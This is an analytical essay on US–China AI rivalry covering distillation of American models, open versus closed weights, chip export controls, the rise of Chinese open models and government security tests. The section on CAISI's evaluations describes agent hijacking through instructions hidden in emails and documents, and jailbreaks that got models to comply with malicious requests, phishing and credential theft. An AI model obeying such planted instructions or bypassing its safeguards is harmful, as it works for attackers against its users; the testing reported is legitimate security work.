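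Chinese military researchers have used closed American models too, as ChatBIT's creators used Llama. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, many collected by the Jamestown Foundation. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries. They did this because they considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified material and wanted one that ran entirely inside military networks. ChatBIT's creators did not need this step because they could run Llama on their own machines from the start.

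Some of the other papers provide less evidence about the use of American technology. In one, a PLA university used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so it could run on a drone. This kind of distillation is routine engineering and doesn't have to involve a foreign model.

### Whether these leaks support Zuckerberg

Zuckerberg can fairly claim that closing models did not keep them out of China. Anthropic had banned Chinese customers, monitored for cheating and employed people to stop it, but three competitors still got millions of answers from its models. The PLA used GPT-3.5 as well as Llama. In his letter, Zuckerberg was wrong about the method, because he worried about stolen weights and overlooked purchased answers, but he was right that a closed developer would struggle to control who learned from its models.

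His critics can reply that distilling a model yields much less than downloading it. Someone who downloads Llama gets all of its abilities immediately, can keep them for good and leaves no record of how they use them. To distil Claude, a competitor has to pay for each answer, choose which skills to copy and already own a model good enough to learn from the answers. Anthropic can also close the accounts. It learned which abilities each competitor was after and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, which it could not have done if Claude had been open.

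Closed developers also have defences they have not fully used. The US agencies suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. This could work, but honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for universities, startups and security researchers, the account types that distillers exploited most. Each measure makes distillation slower or more expensive but does not end it.

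It is hard to say how much slower Chinese developers' progress would have been without distillation, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of it comes from distillation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the gain from any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied and the developer copying it. In the Reuters review carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington saw large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

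DeepSeek's case favours the second view, at least for R1. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to the company, under 1 per cent of the total it reported. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of how DeepSeek had trained R1. The company had largely done so by having the model attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. DeepSeek said it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though text written by other AI systems was probably among the web pages in its training data. A model that learns from its own successful attempts can in principle surpass the model it was distilled from. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was therefore too confident in saying that because the Chinese distil American models "they can never get ahead of us".

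Chinese developers often publish their weights, which creates a further problem for closed American companies. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* treats this as one of several national security reasons for acting against distillation, along with Chinese companies' weaker safety practices and the danger of China having better models than the United States. Through distillation, an ability that Anthropic sells under supervision can pass into a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic warns that the copy is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. Even a company that never releases its weights can therefore contribute unwillingly to an open model some months later.

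The access claim is therefore right if it means that closing models cannot keep American AI out of China indefinitely, but wrong if it means that closing them makes no difference. Chinese developers get less from a closed model, get it later and pay more for it, and the model's developer can see some of how it is used. The difference is largest for a model well ahead of anything in China, and small for one that Chinese developers can nearly match. Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the second kind, since DeepSeek released a model of comparable or better quality five months later.

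### The case for locking down the labs

Some people shared Zuckerberg's low opinion of security at AI companies but reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2024, a month before the letter, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading developers were practically handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party and should protect those secrets properly.

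Aschenbrenner considered the theft of research methods the most urgent risk. He expected the key discoveries behind human-level AI within a year or two and thought China would steal them if security did not improve. He thought weights would matter most later, once a stolen model could do AI research. He wanted isolated data centres, strict staff vetting and government help, since he did not believe private companies could hold off a major intelligence service alone. He also thought a secure lead would give the United States time to slow down if a model turned out to be dangerous.

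Companies had poor security in 2024 because they chose to save money and avoid inconvenience, and they could choose differently. This weakens the thumb-drive argument, which holds that China could easily steal closed models anyway. Even with the security of 2024, the risk of theft was a poor reason to publish the weights, because publishing them guaranteed China access that theft only might have provided.

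But the proposal has drawbacks that Zuckerberg would point out. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strong protection for research methods to include limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A government that helps to guard the strongest models would also gain influence over them, which is the concentration of power Zuckerberg fears. Guarding the weights also does not stop customers from distilling a model by asking it questions. RAND counted distillation among its 38 forms of attack and suggested limiting how much one account can ask, but a network of 20,000 accounts gets around that limit.

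### Controlling chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put more weight on hardware. In a January 2025 essay, soon after R1's release, he argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and that China's ability to build it would depend largely on how well the United States enforced its export controls on advanced chips. He saw DeepSeek's low costs as part of a normal trend and wrote that developers who find cheaper methods spend the savings on smarter models, so they still want every chip they can get. Amodei had a commercial interest in this argument, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said much the same in 2024. He told an interviewer that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on high-end chips was.

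Chip controls have an advantage over secrecy because chips are much harder to copy than model weights. Once someone has copied a model's weights, a thousand others can copy them almost for free. Each chip has to come from one of a few very advanced factories, and each smuggled chip adds only one to China's supply. The controls still have some effect after weights get out, because running a large model for millions of users takes a lot of hardware. They do much less against a small group that needs only a few copies. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand word pieces.

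Distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers reuse answers that American chips produced, according to the Reuters review. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use the answer to one expensive query repeatedly. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls, because a developer still needs advanced chips to extract answers on a large scale and train on them. Both can be true, since distillation reduces the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level, but having fewer chips limits how much the developer can distill. In November 2026 Washington announced that it would tighten the controls further.

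In Meta's August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that export controls on chips had succeeded in slowing foreign developers and should continue. This doesn't contradict his 2024 argument about China, which concerned model weights. He can consistently hold that chips are worth keeping from China but weights are not, because weights are much easier to copy and move.

He also defended distillation in the essay, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and opposed restrictions on foreign open models. He mainly worried that American developers would fall behind if their own government stopped them from learning this way. Meta has a stake in the question because it reportedly used Alibaba's Qwen in training one of its own models. But the principle as he stated it would protect Moonshot as well as Meta. If the aim is to slow Chinese developers down, he would have to explain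 why they may learn from Claude's answers.

The essay is harder to reconcile with the letter on the value of time. Zuckerberg wrote that competitors copy innovations within months, and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". If so, delaying China's access by months is valuable, and an American company gives up that delay if it publishes its best weights on the day it finishes them.

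## How Chinese open models overtook American ones

Zuckerberg's claim that an open ecosystem would keep the United States and its allies ahead does not depend on keeping technology from China. When he wrote the letter, an American company had the strongest open model and developers were building on Llama more than on any other model, but neither was still true by the autumn of 2025.

### What the numbers measure

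Most of the figures come from Hugging Face, which counts each request for a model's files as a download. Automated software tests add many downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Download totals also reveal little about the most capable models. Wallstreetcn's *Over the Past 7 Months, US Open Models Copied China's Homework* reports that, among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion weights account for only 1 per cent of the site's historical downloads.

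Derivatives are published models made by altering someone else's model, usually through fine-tuning. Counts of them show which models developers build on, but they exclude derivatives that companies keep private, and some of the published ones are spam.

Hosting services run models on their own servers and sell access to them. They measure use in tokens, or word pieces, which reflect real use better than download counts do. But their figures leave out everyone who runs a model at home or buys access from its developer. Most published figures come from one such service, OpenRouter. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, decided against using its data because OpenRouter offers a limited range of models to a limited set of users.

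Test scores measure what a model can do, whether or not anybody uses it. Developers can also train for tests whose questions are public, which makes their models look better than they are.

### When the lead changed hands

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, had the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. They ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses. Over the whole period, American developers had 27.5 per cent of downloads and Chinese developers 6.3 per cent. Among models created in the final year, China was narrowly ahead, with 17.1 per cent to the United States' 15.8 per cent.

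More than half of that final year's downloads were of models credited to neither country. Unaffiliated individuals and international online groups had the largest shares, and many of them repackage companies' models to run on ordinary computers. The national totals therefore depend on who gets credit for repackaged models.

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* attributes much higher figures to the same study, 44.2 per cent for China and 27.9 per cent for the United States. Its table shows 2.7 billion Chinese downloads, more than the 2.2 billion in the study's entire dataset. The higher figures probably come from the study's public dashboard, which uses less precise counts. Both sets of figures put China ahead, but The Decoder's show a much larger lead.

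*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates the change more exactly, to late July 2025, when total downloads of Chinese models since November 2023 passed those of American models. The count covers about 1,500 language models and excludes image generators and other kinds of AI.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, Chinese models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
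| Total downloads, American models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
| Chinese share of new derivatives | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

Running totals of downloads change slowly, so developers must have started to prefer Chinese models before July. American models led by 80 million downloads at the start of March 2025 and trailed by 23 million five months later, so on average people downloaded Chinese models about 20 million more times a month than American ones.

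The exact date of the crossover is less certain than it looks, because Lambert and Brand changed methods at almost the same time. Until July 2025 they used Hugging Face records from which they had removed suspicious spikes. Soon afterwards they switched to figures they collected themselves and did not filter. But this change can't explain a Chinese lead of more than 400 million downloads by the following March, or why derivatives and hosted use moved the same way.

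Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the change. Alibaba publishes them in many sizes, including small ones that run on a laptop or phone. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and had nearly twice as many by March 2026. Six small Qwen3 models together had about as many downloads in February 2026 as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. DeepSeek led among very large models, with 47 per cent of downloads.

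The gap kept growing in 2026. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring review that Chinese models had received 41 per cent of the past year's downloads, more than any other country's. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by the Chinese trade body CCPIT, gives the site's summer figures. People had downloaded Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from Hugging Face so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

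Sources disagree on the period covered by Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, says Qwen reached 3 billion in the past six months, while CCPIT gives 3 billion as the total across all sites since the models first appeared. CCPIT's version is easier to reconcile with the Hugging Face count. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, according to ifeng's *Chinese Models Lead Global Open-Source AI* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report.

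### From Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek

Chinese open models passed American ones in tests about seven months before they passed them in downloads. Researchers disagree about how strong the American models were at the start. In Meta's tests, Llama 3.1 405B came close to GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, gave it 86 on a scale where the best result of each period counts as 100, and concluded that open models had only then caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model. SemiAnalysis judged that DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, matched GPT-4o.

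Human judges reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek V3. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Lambert and Brand compared the best Chinese and American open models on Arena and found that V3 put China ahead in December 2024 and that China then extended its lead.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first such model, o1, only a few months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Developers could now download a type of model that had just been the most advanced on sale. By June, V3 and R1 accounted for as much as 75.6 per cent of the open-model use that OpenRouter reported.

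### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Meta advertised an Arena score that would have put Maverick near the top of the ranking, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 35th, and Dwarkesh Patel asked Zuckerberg about that ranking a few weeks later.

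Developers largely ignored the new models. Llama's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. The zero may leave out a small amount of Llama use, because OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most popular open models each month.

Older Llama models did better than Scout and Maverick. In May 2026, the small version of Llama 3.1 still had more downloads than any other model of its size, with 152 million, while neither Scout nor Maverick was among the ten most downloaded models of its size. Roughly a tenth of new derivatives were also still based on Llama, although Meta had released little for a year. Developers kept using the Llama models they liked, so they had evidently not turned against Meta or its licence.

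Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* states that "2025 saw the end of Llama". Nathan Lambert, who runs Interconnects, included a timeline of important open models in his October 2026 lecture, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). The timeline has 11 entries after Llama 3.1, of which ten are Chinese and one is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Llama 4 is not included.

### The American return in late 2026

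For most of 2026, American companies hardly competed at the largest sizes. Between January and July, the biggest new open model from a Chinese developer each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. In most of those months, the biggest new American one had fewer than 130 billion. The most capable open models have generally been very large, though size alone does not make a model good. Wallstreetcn adds that most of the American open models above 100 billion weights in those months were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some were fine-tuned, while others were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips.

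On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open under a licence with commercial limits. Meta called the 816-billion-weight model the most capable American open model to date. In the same week Reflection, an American startup, announced a strong model called Beam. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without these two releases, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He thought the releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

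Lambert builds open models and campaigns for more American ones, so he has a reason to stress how far behind the United States had fallen. He also counts models rather than companies, so several versions from one developer can be included. But Meta's own headline claim was also limited, to American models.

Lambert placed Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already about two and three months old. He thought it was good enough for many of the companies then moving to open models.

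Moonshot extended its lead on 4 November by publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 1 December Amazon released the weights of Ergo and took the lead among American open models from Meta, which had held it for less than seven weeks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared all of these models on the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to track models over time. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, and Ergo had 323. Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model from Anthropic, led overall with 368.

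The best American open model was therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one. The gap was much smaller than in September, and it may change again soon, since Lambert had heard that other American companies were also preparing open models.

### The lead that closed models kept

The best open models are Chinese, but the best models overall are still American and closed. Raschka measured how far each open model lagged behind closed ones as the time between the day a closed model first reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public.

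| Open model | Released | Days behind closed models at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the frontier than most of the Chinese models that replaced it. The gap between open and closed models has not narrowed much since 2024, and the main change is that the leading open models are now Chinese rather than American. Llama's 71-day lag may be an underestimate, though. Counting back 71 days from its release gives 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Raschka's chart begins that month. If an older closed model had already reached the same score, the true lag was longer.

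A lag also grows every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, so the latest estimate of the gap is about three months.

Other estimates are mostly a little higher. Epoch AI put the average gap at around three months in October 2025, and at four months for the period since January 2026, which is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. In its September ranking, closed models took the first four places and open models the next four.

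The size of the gap depends on the kind of work. In a software engineering test in Hugging Face's autumn report, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69 per cent of the tasks, one point less than Claude Fable 5 and five less than the best model. But on a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63, while most open models scored under 10. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking, of six to seven months, even for GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking.

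Public tests probably understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind when the questions were public and eight to ten months behind when they were private. This could happen if some developers trained their models on material close to the public questions. Private tests might also differ in other ways, such as covering harder or more unusual work.

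None of these estimates measures the whole gap between the two countries. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A Chinese company could also have a closed model better than its open ones. The estimates do show that in December 2026 a customer who wanted the strongest available model had to buy it from an American company that kept its weights private.

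### The letter's two forecasts

Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would become the most advanced model in the industry starting in 2025 was wrong. Llama 4 was not the most advanced open model when it came out. Meta has since moved to a new family of models called Muse. The company came closest to the forecast in October 2026 with Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional tests.

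His forecast that most developers would turn to open models after Llama 3.1 was more accurate. Total downloads of the models that Lambert and Brand follow rose sixfold in the year to March 2026. Among the latest papers at the three main machine learning conferences, three times as many used only open models as used only closed ones, according to Hugging Face's autumn report.

Commercial developers are harder to count. Long reports in *Chinese Open-Source Model Downloads Overtake America's* that the six most popular models on OpenRouter in mid-2026 were all Chinese, with Claude Opus 4.7 seventh. That ranking probably understates the use of closed models, because many of their customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Long also cites figures from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, where open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June and closed models still handled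 most.

The forecast was right about the direction of change, but its claim about "most developers" has not come true outside research. Llama 3.1 set off a burst of activity, and Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 per cent in the month after the release. The later and much larger growth came mainly from Qwen and DeepSeek.

### Why the American lead disappeared

Some of this evidence suggests that Zuckerberg was right about openness and that China benefited from it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US commission that advises Congress on China, describes a cycle in which free weights and low prices attract users around the world, wide use helps developers improve the models, and better models attract more users. Chinese companies behaved as if they believed this. After R1's success, Baidu and MiniMax gave up their preference for closed models, and Baidu went from no releases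 on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025.

Developers also seem to have made a habit of building on Qwen. Hugging Face counted between 180 and 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, according to its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. The number should have fallen between launches if only new releases had drawn developers.

A less favourable interpretation is that Zuckerberg was wrong to argue in his letter that American openness would secure an American lead. Meta published its best weights throughout this period and lost its developers anyway. Companies in any country can publish weights, so doing it first gives a country no lasting advantage. The American companies that still lead rejected Zuckerberg's advice to publish theirs.

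These interpretations are partly compatible, since openness could draw developers to the best open model, whatever country it comes from. They differ on whether better American open models would have kept the lead and whether having more developers helps a company build stronger models.

Llama 4 complicates the question about better American models, because Meta may simply have made a poor model, which would not be evidence for or against openness. But Meta's decline had begun before Llama 4. Its share of new derivatives peaked in August 2024, and Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 that September. DeepSeek V3 took the lead in tests in December, four months before Llama 4 came out. Llama 4 did not reverse the decline, though a stronger model might have, and Meta released little over the next year that could.

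The popularity of gpt-oss suggests that good American models can still attract developers. By May 2026 the larger gpt-oss model had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as any other model in its size range. Lambert says Western open models are regularly used far more than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even when the Chinese ones come out first. If that is right, American companies lost developers mostly because they offered too few good open models.

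The releases of late 2026 will test whether China's lead in adoption will last. If Muse Spark Open and Ergo gain users quickly despite scoring below Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lead was mostly due to a shortage of strong American open models, and American companies can win it back. If a later American model scores higher than every Chinese one and developers still build on Qwen, early openness will have given China a lasting advantage, which would support Zuckerberg's view of how ecosystems work. The early figures are too small to settle the question. Muse Glimmer, a smaller open model that Meta released in August, had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November.

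There is less evidence that wide use makes the next model stronger. If Luong's cycle were powerful, Chinese open models should be catching up with American closed ones, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap grew from about three months to about four. The gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro was smaller, at 64 days, but that is only one model. Wide use could still have helped, because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and might have fallen further behind without outside developers' work. The case would be stronger if researchers could trace particular improvements from outside developers into later versions of Qwen or Kimi, and show that closed companies did not find them just as quickly on their own.

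## Why it matters whose open models are used

The leadership claim holds only if a country benefits when the rest of the world builds on its open models. Zuckerberg mostly took this for granted in 2024. He was more specific in Meta's August 2026 essay, writing that the leading AI systems should "encode our values, grow our economy, and advance national security", and that America could best ensure this by distributing its systems widely. Others also cite influence over technical standards and leverage over foreign customers who come to depend on the supplier.

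Each of these expected benefits can now be checked against China's experience. If Zuckerberg was right about what America would gain from the spread of Llama, China should be gaining the same from the spread of Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, including in the United States.

### American products built on Chinese models

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a report carried by Slashdot. Such use is legal, and the heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI startup Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models as a way to cut costs.

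In April 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere. Their chairmen declared that the two companies' choice of models threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). The select committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published their findings in November, after also questioning the delivery company DoorDash. They concluded that American businesses already used Chinese open models widely, mainly because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that much of this use was hard to trace. A company can download a model, alter it, rename it and sell it inside another product without disclosing its origin.

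Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Meta had used Qwen, Alibaba's open model, in developing a new model code-named Avocado. People familiar with the matter said Meta might keep Avocado closed and sell access to it. So a Chinese company's open release helped an American competitor, and Alibaba had no way to refuse or charge Meta.

### Money and standards

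Open weights earn their developer nothing directly. An American company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on rented American servers pays the server owner, who probably bought the chips from Nvidia, but pays Alibaba nothing. Much of the immediate economic gain from a free model therefore goes to its users, whatever country they are in.

The developer hopes to earn money later from customers who buy hosted access or support. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had doubled its revenue every year since 2022, reaching $105 million in 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the company's market value at about $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when it listed its shares that January. The July value was more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, so investors were betting on future profits. The House committees found that state investment funds and subsidised computing were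 helping leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

China may gain more by taking business from American companies. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models that customers can run and adapt themselves. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to this alternative. If free models push prices down, closed developers have less to spend on research. That would be a strategic gain for China, though American customers would benefit from lower prices in the meantime.

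The argument that a country gains influence when its open models become standards is weaker. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 argued that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, and so had geostrategic value. But Linux, which Zuckerberg cited as a precedent, began in Finland and gave the country little influence over the companies that built on it. Meta set something close to a standard in 2023, when DeepSeek and 01.AI copied Llama's architecture, and within two years DeepSeek had a better model than Meta. Much of the software around Chinese models is still American in origin. TechInformed reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on programs that include vLLM and SGLang. Both grew out of work at American universities.

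Standards for open models would matter more if they led to hardware sales. If the most popular open models ran best on Chinese chips, companies that chose those models would have a reason to buy the chips too.

### Whether the models carry political values

China's rules require AI companies to control political content, and some of the resulting censorship remains in their models' weights. The latest censorship scores published by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, appear to be from December 2025. In those tests, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese, compared with 7 per cent in English. CAISI described the censorship in Spanish and Arabic as minimal.

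*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a broader test by Vals AI, a model evaluation company. Vals put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages and scored the answers from −1, least favourable to China, to +1. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Some Chinese models criticised Beijing bluntly. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence.

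Refusals were a poor guide to a model's politics. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the official position instead. A user notices a refusal more easily than a slanted answer. Vals also found that during routine work, some models, including OpenAI's newest image generator, inserted official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China.

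Vals counted an answer as pro-China partly by whether it would look favourable to the Chinese government from a Western liberal-democratic point of view. That standard is reasonable for Western customers, but it measures how far an answer is from one set of values and can't show which answers are neutral.

Developers can reduce the slant, as Perplexity tried to do with R1, but apparently cannot remove it. Ozerov found that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, although the original model's positions still sometimes appeared. According to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, a Swedish-funded study tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese information controls. The study found traces of these controls in languages including Japanese, Hindi and Malay.

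It is uncertain how much this helps China. The studies above measure what models write, and none shows that readers changed their minds. An Airbnb guest asking about a refund will probably never ask about Tiananmen Square. Customers also don't seem to mind the censorship much. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others have become competitive worldwide despite it. Influence is more plausible where people use a model to learn history or summarise the news, especially in Chinese. The CrowdStrike study also suggests that political training can affect non-political work.

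Zuckerberg wants American models to encode American values, but in the same essay he writes that an agent should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". This weakens his argument, because the easier it is to change an open model's values, the less its country of origin matters. At most, America would gain influence over the default values, which many users never change.

### What the government's security tests found

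CAISI has tested Chinese models repeatedly since 2025, and its results have changed a good deal. Its tests include agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of the user. They also include jailbreaking, in which the user words a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards.

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure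 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In a simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

Nine months later, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2.

| Chinese model (date of CAISI's report) | Performance | Party narratives | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading ones as US models | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as US frontier models to obey the attacker |
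| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering | Agreed with 26% in Chinese, 7% in English | No result published |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months before it | Not tested | No publicly known attack succeeded |

The two percentages for Kimi can't be compared with the DeepSeek result, because CAISI had expanded its set of questions.

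To test hijacking, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents. None worked. When an automated system designed attacks specifically for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models in the test but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks and weren't described as malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

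The performance results also show why CAISI keeps some benchmarks private. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On CAISI's unpublished test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

CAISI's newest published evaluation, a joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July, covered only hacking and based its overall estimate of that ability on a single benchmark. The House committees report that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since rated a newer Z.ai model the most capable open model yet at cyber tasks.

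### Objections to the tests

Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes models with their safeguards removed, called the DeepSeek evaluation a political hit piece. He objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks, that CAISI did not check American models for American bias, and that it did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. The last objection is only partly right. CAISI included gpt-oss but left out Llama and Mistral, and its headline figures mostly compare DeepSeek with American models as a group. Hartford suspects that DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training, in which case the weakness would be due to budget rather than nationality.

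The GLM-5.2 results support him on hijacking. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, resisted every public attack less than a year after DeepSeek's had failed badly, so the weakness did not come from being Chinese or open.

Hartford also accused the government of confusing DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with its weights, which send no data anywhere when people run them on their own machines. The distinction is correct and important. But according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), CAISI ran the weights itself, so its hijacking results also apply to people who download the model. A hijacked agent could give a criminal someone's password without sending any data to China. Hartford adds that CAISI found no backdoor in the weights, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can yet rule one out by inspecting the weights.

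The GLM-5.2 evaluation has a different weakness. In the security and safeguard tests, CAISI ran the closed American models with the extra filters that their developers provide to the public, and the Chinese models without any. CAISI disclosed this, and the comparison is useful to a company deciding between buying Claude and running GLM-5.2 with no additions. It is much weaker evidence on whether Chinese open models are riskier than American ones, because an American open model on the same servers would have no filters either. To find out, CAISI would need to test models such as Muse Spark Open or Ergo under the same conditions.

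Hackers can also use open models, a danger that has little to do with which models Americans choose. The House committees cite public reports that hackers broke into several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Attackers use whichever open model works best, so the banks would have been no safer if American companies had led in downloads. The hackers might have used an American model instead.

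### How much a user depends on the supplier

The committees' chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to make foreigners depend on Chinese technology.

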